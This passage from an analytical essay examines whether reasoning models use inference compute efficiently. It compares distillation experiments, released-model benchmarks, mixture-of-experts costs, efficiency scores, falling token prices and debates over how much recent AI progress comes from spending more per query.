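The reasoning students' answers were about 7 times as long as those of instruction-tuned students of the same size on open-ended tasks, and 10 to 15 times as long on multiple-choice ones. By the 2N rule, and leaving out the prompt, a 3B model that writes seven times as many tokens does as much arithmetic as a 21B model with short answers, which is 1.5 times as much as the 14B model it narrowly beat.

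When Boizard and colleagues plotted accuracy against FLOPs, the ranking mostly reversed. Instruction-tuned students lay on or near the Pareto frontier in most comparisons. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 3B reasoning student used about ten times as much inference compute as a 7B instruction-tuned student that scored about the same. Reasoning students reached the frontier only on open-ended tasks and at sizes of 7B or more.

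At 7B, reasoning added about as many points on multiple-choice math (21.8) as on open-ended math (21.3). The answer format matters because the compute needed for that gain differs. This is probably because a direct answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short.

The result for the largest students is weaker than it sounds because the experiment had no instruction-tuned models above 14B to compare with them at equal FLOPs. The 14B reasoning student had the highest average score on every kind of task, so it lies on the frontier by definition, but a larger instruction-tuned model might do as well for the same FLOPs. Boizard and colleagues extended the curves with a fitted formula. A rough calculation is also possible for open-ended math, where each doubling of the instruction-tuned student's size added about 7.5 points on average. If that continued, a 49B model, which would match the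 7B reasoning student's FLOPs, would score about 67%, compared with the reasoning student's 66.3%. A 98B model, which would match the 14B reasoning student's FLOPs, would score about 75%, compared with 74.7%. I would call both comparisons a tie. The choice then depends on other constraints, since the small reasoning model needs less memory and the large instruction-tuned one answers sooner.

Long training examples also increase training compute. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7B instruction-tuned student reached similar accuracy to a 3B reasoning student with a fifth of the training compute. Boizard and colleagues write that no reasoning student of any size matched an instruction-tuned one trained with equal compute. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that reasoning reliably reaches the training frontier from 7B upward.

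The researchers repeated the experiment with Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-49B as the teacher and Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters as students, using 200,000 training pairs. They report that the main findings held, so the pattern isn't limited to Qwen models.

They also found that some of the benefit of reasoning data doesn't require long answers. When they shuffled short-answer and reasoning examples together and kept reasoning below half of the total, students improved on mathematics while still answering briefly. Above half, the students almost always gave long answers. Training on short answers first and reasoning afterwards captured most of the gain on open-ended math with only 25% reasoning data, but these students wrote long answers.

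### Nineteen released models

Prucs and colleagues ran 19 open-weight models on five benchmarks: the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, the 2025 AIME, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and GPQA Diamond. Each model made one attempt per question and could write until its context window was full. The 19 include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b three times, once for each effort level.

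Researchers concluded that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could match models with 30 billion or more while using less compute, by reasoning for longer. For example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 76.7% of the AIME problems, compared with 26.7% for Gemma 3 27B. On GPQA Diamond, the two models scored 63.1% and 49.0%, respectively.

More compute raised scores only up to a point. Scores levelled off below about 10¹⁶ FLOPs per query on GSM8K and MATH, and at much larger budgets on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Some of the models never came near the top scores on the harder tests, however many tokens they generated.

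Individual scores from this study may be unreliable. AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Some models also did far worse than their developers had reported. DeepSeek's distilled 8B model scored 50.0% on AIME, against a reported 76.3%, and 23.3% on HMMT, against a reported 61.5%. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against a reported 68.9%. One possible cause is a penalty that Prucs and colleagues applied to every model to prevent loops. It makes a token less likely each time it appears, and even a small penalty adds up over many thousands of tokens. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking came within five points of its published AIME score with the same penalty, so this can't be the whole explanation.

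### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Boizard and colleagues changed only the answer format and the size of the student, whereas released models differ in almost every respect. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma 3 27B, for example, differ in developer, training data, release date and whether they had reasoning training. The 50-point gap between them on AIME shows that a well-trained small reasoning model can beat a larger model without reasoning training. It doesn't show how a 27B reasoning model from Google, or a larger short-answer model from Alibaba, would have scored if developed with the same effort.

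The benchmarks differ too. Four of the five that Prucs and colleagues used are open-ended mathematics, where Boizard and colleagues also found reasoning most competitive.

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase, scored 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, the same as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and the two were within a point of each other on GSM8K and MATH. The 30B model has 3 billion active parameters, so it does less arithmetic per token than the 4B model, and it presumably wrote fewer tokens as well. The model with short answers was therefore more efficient on these three benchmarks. On AIME and HMMT, the small reasoning model was ahead by 23 and 13 points, so the extra compute improved its scores. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so these results are close to the pattern in the controlled experiment.

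Results on the easier mathematics benchmarks suggest that problem difficulty also matters. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores and token counts for two models derived from the Qwen2.5-Math family, the 7B instruction-tuned version and a 1.5B reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Applying the 2N rule to their token counts gives the following comparison on MATH, whose problems have five difficulty levels.

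| MATH level | 7B instruction-tuned, solved | Trillion FLOPs per problem | 1.5B reasoning, solved | Trillion FLOPs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.7% | 5.2 | 92.1% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 93.8% | 6.3 | 91.8% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 93.9% | 8.0 | 85.7% | 7.6 |
| 4 | 81.6% | 10.7 | 79.4% | 12.0 |
| 5 (hardest) | 64.6% | 14.2 | 71.0% | 20.5 |

At level 3 the two models use almost the same number of FLOPs, and the larger, instruction-tuned model scores 8 points higher. At level 5 the small reasoning model scores 6 points higher but uses 1.4 times as much compute. On the 2024 AIME, which is harder still, the reasoning model solved 46% of the problems within three attempts and the instruction-tuned model solved 24%. The reasoning model used 1.9 times as many FLOPs per attempt. A long chain of thought is therefore a poor use of compute on problems that a larger model can solve directly, but a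 much better one on problems where short answers mostly fail.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Boizard and colleagues tested no model above 14B and none trained with reinforcement learning. They chose distillation partly because it works better than reinforcement learning for small models. DeepSeek, for instance, reported an average score of 71.6 for a small model distilled from R1 and 58.5 for one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Work published in 2026 covers larger models and reinforcement learning, but without the kind of paired training data that made Boizard and colleagues' experiment well controlled.

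*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models of 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters with reasoning switched on and off, which kept the weights fixed, and gave both modes the same limit on output tokens. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, the 8B model solved 93.1% of the problems without reasoning and 56.9% with it. Reasoning matched the accuracy of answering without it only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 without it. The 27B model was still more accurate without reasoning at a limit of 4,096 tokens, solving 98.0% of the problems compared with 87.5%. On MATH, accuracy was also higher without reasoning at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

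Most of this gap comes from truncation. Accuracy with reasoning is the average of two groups, weighted by their sizes:

accuracy = F × α_c + (1 − F) × α_t

F is the share of chains that finish within the limit, α_c is the accuracy of those that finish and α_t is the accuracy of those that don't. For the 8B model at 512 tokens, 37.4% of the chains finished and 99.0% of these were right. Of the rest, 31.8% were right, so overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. The direct mode therefore looks better at small limits largely because unfinished chains often contain no answer.

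Nie and colleagues also conclude that the penalty for reasoning under a tight limit grows with model size, since it roughly doubled between the 8B and the 27B model. But the 8B model is from the Qwen3 generation, while the 9B and 27B models are from Qwen3.5 and had nearly the same penalty (77.7 and 77.1 points). The newer generation's longer reasoning chains are therefore a better explanation than size.

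Prompt length also matters. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B on conversations, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised scores on most of the benchmarks and made Gemma's outputs 3.7 times as long and Qwen's 5.5 times. But the models read about 9,000 tokens of input for each answer and wrote only about 350 without reasoning. By the 2N rule, reasoning therefore added only about 10% to Gemma's FLOPs and 18% to Qwen's, assuming the models had to process all the input. Boizard and colleagues' ratio of 7 to 15 carries over to total FLOPs only when prompts are short. In reasoning mode, Qwen wrote 1.6 times as many tokens as Gemma but scored lower.

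Shim and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with Olmo 3, an open model family with 7B and 32B versions. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the 32B models were more accurate and used fewer tokens than the 7B ones. But a 32B model does about 4.6 times as much arithmetic per token, so the 7B model uses less compute unless it writes more than about 4.6 times as many tokens. At both sizes, the versions trained with reinforcement learning wrote more than those trained only on example answers, for modest gains in accuracy. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends on the final answer and does not penalize length.

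Reported results for DeepScaleR-Preview, a 1.5B model made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled model, suggest that the training lengthened answers to easy problems but not to hard ones. On GSM-Plus, its answers were 2.3 times as long as the original model's, and its score rose from 79.4% to 85.4%. On the harder 2024 AIME, its answers were 40% shorter, and its score rose from 46% to 58%. The training therefore made the model more efficient on the problems where it had been using most of its tokens.

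### The lead of mixture-of-experts models

In Prucs and colleagues' comparison, mixture-of-experts models led the frontier, most clearly on AIME, HMMT and GPQA Diamond. Because these models use few operations per token, they can generate a long chain of thought before using as many FLOPs as a dense model.

The mixture-of-experts models' lead rests on only two designs, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. Both came out in mid-2025, after most of the dense models in the test, so better training probably accounts for some of the lead. The fairest comparison is between Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and the dense Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which belong to the same family and came out the same summer. The mixture-of-experts model scored 7 points higher on AIME, 17 on HMMT and 9 on GPQA Diamond, with 3 billion active parameters to the dense model's 4 billion. If Prucs and colleagues overestimated the compute it uses,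 as the expert width they list suggests, its lead at equal compute is larger than they show.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared a dense 27B Qwen model with a 35B mixture-of-experts model that has 3 billion active parameters, using both as agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Each model solved 1 of the 12 harder runs in the Qwen 3.5 generation and 4 of 12 in Qwen 3.6. The median run took the mixture-of-experts model 538 seconds in the older generation and 619 in the newer one, while the dense model took 2,777 and 4,492. Twelve runs are too few to show that the two designs are equally capable, but a five- to sevenfold difference in time is hard to attribute to chance.

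A model that uses fewer FLOPs can still need more memory and generate tokens more slowly. Verma compared the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B on 256 GSM8K problems. They scored 93.8% and 92.6%, a difference of three problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B has fewer active parameters, but it used about 70 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17 for Qwen3-4B, and produced 4,618 tokens per second, compared with 12,767.

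*The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) offers an explanation. In a dense model, each read of the weights serves every request in the batch, but in a mixture-of-experts model each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, a share s of 1/16, so in a batch of 64 tokens each read of an expert's weights serves only four tokens on average.

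Adhinarayanan and Jayasena estimate that, to match a mixture-of-experts model's quality, a dense model needs roughly 3 to 6 times as many parameters as the mixture-of-experts model activates per token. If this ratio is q and the mixture-of-experts model activates a fraction s of its parameters per token, it does 1/q as much feed-forward arithmetic per token as the dense model but reads 1/(qs) times as much weight data. With q = 4 and s = 1/16, it does a quarter of the arithmetic and reads four times as much data. Storing all the experts also leaves less memory for each request's cache, which makes batches smaller, so fewer requests share each read of the weights. For DeepSeek-V3 with a context of 128,000 tokens, they estimate that a dense model of equal quality would produce tokens 4.5 times as fast.

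These are calculations by researchers at the chip company AMD, who took q from small models several years old. Chung and colleagues measured energy use under ordinary loads and found the opposite for Qwen 3 30B-A3B, which used far less energy per token than the dense 32B model. Mixture-of-experts models are clearly efficient per operation, but with long contexts that advantage may shrink or disappear in practice.

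### The cost of wrong answers

Prucs and colleagues report that 97% of the models they evaluated used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. No share of 19 models rounds to 97%, so the figure may count each model on each benchmark separately, in which case it would be 92 of 95 pairs.

Other studies also find that models write more when they are wrong, though the size of the gap varies. Boizard and colleagues' reasoning student models wrote twice as much for wrong answers as for right ones at 0.5B and 1.5 times as much at 14B, both above the ratio of 1.23 that Kaiser and colleagues measured. The gaps are larger for recent models on research-level mathematics. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens on correct runs and 63,000 on wrong ones, and GLM 5.1 averaged 18,200 and 62,100.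 *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) had models translate a logic textbook into a form that a computer can check, and failed attempts used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as successful ones at the median.

Some of this isn't waste. Hard questions need longer reasoning and also produce more errors, so wrong answers would be longer on average even if a model wasted no tokens. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) comes closer to measuring waste. It gave models several questions with one shared budget and found that 32% of their reasoning tokens went to questions they also got wrong in a separate attempt with a large budget.

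*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found that Gemma-4-12B used an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens on Arabic questions about facts it didn't know, compared with 561 for facts it did. It also found that 79% to 93% of all reasoning tokens came before a wrong answer, but most of its questions were about facts the models didn't know, so this range is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Accurate models use fewer tokens per question because wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Suppose a right answer takes 1,000 tokens and a wrong one 2,000. A model that is right half the time averages 1,500 tokens per question, while one that is right 90% of the time averages 1,100. This partly explains why larger reasoning models often write less than smaller ones in the same family.

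Boizard and colleagues tried stopping reasoning chains that grew unusually long, with cut-offs at several points in the distribution of answer lengths. Each cut-off saved FLOPs but lost enough accuracy to cancel out the saving, because some long chains would have reached a correct answer. On some mathematics tasks, doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the score.

Nie and colleagues had more success by keeping the unfinished reasoning. Their system first has the model answer directly. If the answer doesn't finish within a small token limit, the model reasons through the problem. If that reasoning is cut off, the model uses the partial reasoning to write an answer in a second pass, with reasoning turned off. With up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, the system solved 74.0% of the MATH problems, compared with 71.0% for ordinary reasoning under the same limit.

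Shim and colleagues changed the training instead. They had a reference model attempt each training problem several times and recorded its average token count τ and a number α, which is 0.9 times its success rate. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer of T tokens earned a bonus proportional to

e^(−αT/τ)

An answer of the reference model's usual length keeps 41% of the bonus on a problem that the reference model always solves, and 91% on one that it solves a tenth of the time. The model therefore learns to shorten its answers mainly on easy problems. On the hardest MATH problems, the trained model used a third fewer tokens than the distilled 1.5B model it started from and solved nearly the same share (70.7% versus 71.0%). On the 2024 AIME, it used 28% fewer tokens and gained 10 points. DeepScaleR-Preview did at least as well on the AIME without any length control, so most of the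 10-point gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general.

Agents can also save compute by recognising when the data can't answer a question. *CausalDS* (2026) gave data-science agents some questions of this kind. Agents that answered anyway used a median of 116,000 tokens, compared with 26,000 for those that correctly declined.

### A score that changes with its unit

To rank models by a single number, Prucs and colleagues divide a model's average accuracy by the logarithm of its average FLOPs per query:

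score = accuracy / log₁₀(FLOPs)

Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly with 10¹⁶ FLOPs per query, and model B answers 69% with 10¹⁴. The table gives their scores with compute measured in FLOPs and in trillions of FLOPs.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 0.80 / 16 = 0.0500 | 0.69 / 14 = 0.0493 | A |
| Trillions of FLOPs | 0.80 / 4 = 0.200 | 0.69 / 2 = 0.345 | B |

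Writing the compute in trillions of FLOPs subtracts 12 from the logarithm in each score's denominator, which changes the ratios between scores even though the models are the same. With 10¹⁶ FLOPs as the unit, model A's score would require dividing by zero and model B's would be negative.

When compute is measured in plain FLOPs, the score ranks models almost by accuracy alone. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs raises the denominator, which is a logarithm, only from 15 to 16, so a model that scores 60% with the smaller budget needs only 64% with the larger one to keep the same efficiency score. A model that used ten times as much compute to gain six points would therefore count as more efficient. Prucs and colleagues find that the score rose between mid-2023 and mid-2025 and interpret this as a sign of growing efficiency, but most of the rise could come from higher accuracy.

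Correct answers per FLOP would avoid the problem, because a change of unit multiplies every model's score by the same factor. Kaiser and colleagues use the equivalent for tokens, which they break down into the share of attempts that finish, times the accuracy of those that finish, divided by the average length. When two models are compared, the logarithms of their ratios on these three factors add up to the logarithm of their overall ratio, which shows whether the weaker model is running out of tokens, reasoning badly or writing too much. Measured in correct answers per FLOP, model B is 86 times as efficient as model A. But a tiny model that answers 10% of questions with 10¹² FLOPs would score higher than both, so the measure is useful only for models of similar accuracy.

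*OckBench* (2025) subtracts a penalty for length instead of dividing:

score = accuracy − λ × log(T/C + 1)

T is the average number of output tokens, λ is 10 and C is 10,000 tokens. C has the same unit as T, so the ranking doesn't depend on the unit. If the logarithm is natural, an average answer of 10,000 tokens lowers the score by about 7 points and one of 100,000 tokens by about 24. The benchmark's makers chose λ and C partly because these values rank stronger models above weaker ones, so the score can't be independent evidence that those models are better. Another weakness is that the score counts tokens instead of FLOPs.

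Neither model A nor model B beats the other on both accuracy and compute, so both belong on the Pareto frontier. Ranking one above the other requires an assumption about how much compute an extra correct answer is worth. The logarithmic score makes this assumption implicitly through its choice of unit, but it is better to state it. Model A uses 9.9 × 10¹⁵ more FLOPs per query than model B and its accuracy is 0.11 higher, so it is the better choice if an extra correct answer is worth more than 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to the user.

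*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) does the same in money by putting a price on each mistake and adding it to the cost of the query. On difficult MATH problems, the reasoning models of the time were better value when a mistake cost more than $0.20. That threshold will have moved as prices and models changed, but the method still works. For a research comparison, I would publish the frontier in FLOPs with each model's accuracy and token counts, and add a break-even value like this wherever a reader has to choose between two models on the frontier.

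## How much recent progress comes from spending more per query

A new model may score higher than an old one because it is a better model, or only because it uses more compute per query. Developers pay for training once and can spread that cost over all later queries, but every query adds its own inference cost. If developers keep raising scores by spending ten times as much per query, after a few such steps the answers cost more than they are worth. Anyone extrapolating from past benchmark scores therefore needs to know how much of the rise came from spending more per query.

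### Price as a stand-in for operations

FLOPs per query would be the natural unit for separating the two causes, but outsiders can't calculate them for closed models. Researchers mostly use the price per task instead, which is the number of tokens a model used times the price per token. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, uses public retail prices and doesn't try to estimate a company's margins or its cost of serving the model.

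A model's retail price can change even when the number of FLOPs per query doesn't. According to MindStudio, GPT-6 Astra has a "fast mode" that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, though an answer presumably takes the same number of FLOPs. Fast responses cost more because they require smaller batches. In comments on their 2025 post about token prices, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many providers probably set prices with fast responses in mind. They hoped to reduce the distortion by always using the price from the cheapest provider of each model.

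Prices can also stay the same while the amount of computation needed to run a model changes. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found only one closed model whose token price changed after launch. If a company finds a cheaper way to run a model, the saving usually shows up only in the price of its next model, combined with the effects of other changes.

An answer can become cheaper without using fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. Part of the fall in prices can therefore come from chips that suit the work better.

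### Cost-of-pass

A cheap attempt that usually fails can cost more in the end than an expensive one that usually works. In 2025 Erol and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this, the cost-of-pass:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt succeeds

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get one correct answer. The expected cost of that answer, called the cost-of-pass, is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by p. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. One that costs 12 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 15 cents, so its correct answers are cheaper even though each attempt costs six times as much.

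The formula leaves out the cost of checking answers. If a person spends 10 cents' worth of time checking each attempt, the totals become (2 + 10) / 0.1, or $1.20, for the first model and (12 + 10) / 0.8, or about 28 cents, for the second. The measure also has no finite value for a task the model never solves.

Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol's group found the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on 500 MATH problems and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. The probability of success doesn't change at a fixed score, so these rates can be compared with how fast the price of running a benchmark falls.

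### The falling price of a given score

To measure that rate, Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's pages. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), and a set of practice papers for the AIME. Multiplying tokens by prices gives the cost of running each benchmark once. The GPQA data contain 138 prices for 93 models, but the SWE-bench Verified data contain only 21 prices for 19 models.

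They then fitted

log(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(S) + β₂ × t

where P is the price of running the benchmark, S is the model's score and t is the date in years. The logit, ln(S / (1 − S)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in price among models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond the result corresponds to a β₂ of −0.725 in base-10 logarithms, which means that the price of any given score fell 5.3-fold a year.

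The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals for the first column.

| Benchmark | All good-value models | Open-weight only | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
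| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as a five- to tenfold fall each year. To isolate technical progress, they use open-weight models, which face the most price competition. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the open-weight rate by that factor leaves about a threefold fall each year, which they credit to better algorithms. They attribute the gap between the first two columns, a factor of 1.2 on GPQA and 2.5 on AIME, to competition reducing the margins on closed models.

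The two matching figures make the threefold estimate look more reliable than it is. Like the group's 2025 estimate, it includes savings that don't reduce FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study that found 3.1-fold gains in energy efficiency at fixed hardware, but those gains accumulated between 2023 and 2025, so the yearly gain was about 1.8-fold. The estimate also covers only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone.

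Prices fell fastest for the highest-scoring models. The researchers grouped models by GPQA score and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group, which fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold a year in the bottom group. Distillation may explain some of this, since it can begin as soon as a leading model appears.

### Why token prices fall faster

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published much higher rates in 2025, which Gundlach and colleagues quote as 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Both figures compare prices per token for models with equal scores, so they don't reflect how many tokens each model needs to reach that score.

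Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, so an answer costs 1 cent. A newer reasoning model costs 50 cents per million tokens but writes 8,000 tokens per answer to reach the same score, so an answer costs 0.4 cents. The price per token has fallen 20-fold, but the price per answer has fallen only 2.5-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues give two more reasons for the gap. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also cover nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

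In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI calls its own token-price data less than ideal evidence because the data leave out reasoning models and are unusually vulnerable to developers training toward the benchmark. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold per year.

The same article contains an example in which token prices mislead in the opposite direction. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much, and a comparison of token prices would have made the newer model look less efficient.

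### The rising cost of the best score

The best available score keeps getting more expensive to reach, even as the cost of reaching any given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

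At the low ends of both ranges, if the record score costs $1 to reach this year, the same score will cost about 20 cents next year, and next year's record will cost about $3, or 15 times as much. These trends rest on few models, because only seven set a record on GPQA during the period and five did on each of the other benchmarks.

To find out how much of the progress came with higher spending, the researchers ran a regression twice. The first predicts the logit of a model's score from its date alone, and the second adds the logarithm of its price. If the yearly gain shrinks once price is included, newer models scored higher partly because they cost more to run.

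| Benchmark | Yearly gain (logit), date only | Yearly gain at fixed price | Share tied to higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| AIME practice papers | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA, the first rate would take the good-value models from 50% to about 79% in a year, compared with about 66% at a fixed price.

A dollar buys more computation each year, so a fixed price doesn't mean a fixed number of operations. Removing the 1.43-fold yearly hardware gain lowers the fixed-budget figure for GPQA from 0.68 to about 0.59, which raises the share tied to more computation from 48% to about 55%.

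The result depends on which models are included. Among the seven record-holders on GPQA, the yearly gain was 1.00 with or without price in the regression. Comparing that with the fixed-price rate of 0.68 suggests that about a third of the record trend came with higher spending. "About half" fairly describes the good-value models on this one benchmark, but it is an association, since a higher price can reflect a larger model as well as a longer answer.

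Gundlach and colleagues suspect that scores on AIME and SWE-bench Verified depend less on price because reinforcement learning has improved models at mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of each query.

### Ord's case that progress is mostly spending

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued in several essays that spending explains much more of the recent progress. The first, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), is about how to read the charts companies publish. OpenAI showed o1's scores rising in a straight line as test-time compute increased, on an axis where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. If a system on such a line goes from 20% to 40% when spending rises from $1 to $10 per question, it will need $100 to reach 60% and $1,000 to reach 80%.

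Ord calls exponentially rising cost the signature of brute force. In *Large Language Monkeys*, repeated attempts with an ordinary model produced similar straight lines. Ord guessed that o1 did better than that but noted that this can't be determined from the chart. Clear evidence of progress would be a steeper line or a higher plateau when the old and new systems are tested at overlapping budgets.

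OpenAI's next model, o3, had no such overlap. On ARC-AGI-1, its low-compute version used more than ten times as much compute as the low version of o1, and its high-compute version used more than a thousand times as much. So the jump in scores could have come from a better model, more compute per query, or both.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the gain from training from the gain from longer reasoning for one pair of models. Like Epoch AI in its compute-equivalent estimate, Ord assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Plotting 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets against the number of output tokens gives a line. The line's height at 3.5 Sonnet's token count is the score 3.7 Sonnet would get with equally short answers. The gap between that score and 3.5 Sonnet's actual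 score is the gain from training, and any further rise along the line is the gain from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| AIME practice papers | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had divided the gain about equally between training and inference. Its estimate differs from Ord's mostly because of 3.7 Sonnet's mode without extended thinking, which already writes longer answers than 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI credited that mode's whole lead to training, while Ord credited part of it to the extra tokens.

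Ord's split describes spending well but explains the causes of progress less well. The older model could not have gained 45 points on AIME by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use long chains of thought. Most of the 45 points required both the extra tokens and the training that made them useful.

On the same AIME papers, Gundlach and colleagues attributed only 15% of progress to higher prices. This is consistent with Ord's result if models first improve by writing much longer answers and the same scores later become cheaper to reach. Ord compared the number of tokens used by one model and its immediate predecessor, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the dollar costs of dozens of models over 19 months. By the end of that period, smaller reasoning models were reaching the same scores at a lower price per token. In one case, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the papers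 matched the score of a $1.00 model within about three months.

### Whether agents are getting more expensive per hour of work

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* extended the argument to agents in December 2025. METR's time horizons have been growing exponentially, but if the cost per task is growing even faster, agents are becoming less competitive with human workers even as they improve. Ord therefore divided the cost of a task by the number of hours a person would need for it.

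METR published a chart of time horizon against cost for several models. Ord calls the point on each model's curve with the lowest cost per hour its sweet spot. Because both axes are logarithmic, this is where a line with a slope of 1 touches the curve. The cost at the sweet spot ranged from about $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

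The cost per hour climbs steeply past the sweet spot. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending.

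Ord cautions that the chart covers few models and that METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the price of o1, which could make those models look several times more expensive than they are.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) replied that a longer task takes more tokens for the same reason that it takes a person more hours, so the relevant measure is cost as a fraction of the human cost. Suppose one model does a one-hour job for $2 when a person would charge $100, and its successor does an eight-hour job for $16 when a person would charge $800. The second job costs eight times as much, but both models cost 2% of the human price, and nothing prevents the next model from repeating the step. If the successor instead spent $100 on a two-hour job, it would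 cost half as much as a person. Developers can make gains by spending a larger share of the human price only until the AI costs as much as the worker.

Greenblatt only suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, and the supporting charts used invented data. The models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad were a likely exception because they used much more compute relative to human cost.

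A follow-up analysis of inference costs on METR's tasks, cited by Redwood Research, divides the AI's cost on each task it solved by the cost of a human doing the same task. On tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, recent leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Limiting the AI to a quarter, or even a thirty-second, of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

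It also explains why Ord got such different numbers. The cost on METR's chart is the spending limit for each task. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the limit must be high enough to cover those, and dividing it by the shorter horizon inflates the hourly cost. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach that range.

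The follow-up is also biased because it counts only solved tasks, and models tend to solve the tasks that are cheap for them. Dividing by the success rate, as cost-of-pass does, raises the cost at a 50% horizon from 3% to about 6% of the human price, or somewhat more if failed attempts cost more than successful ones. The follow-up also had to estimate costs from total token counts by assuming equal amounts of input and output. If those counts include cached text, which makes up a growing part of long agent runs, the follow-up overstated the cost of longer tasks most, and correcting this would strengthen its conclusion.

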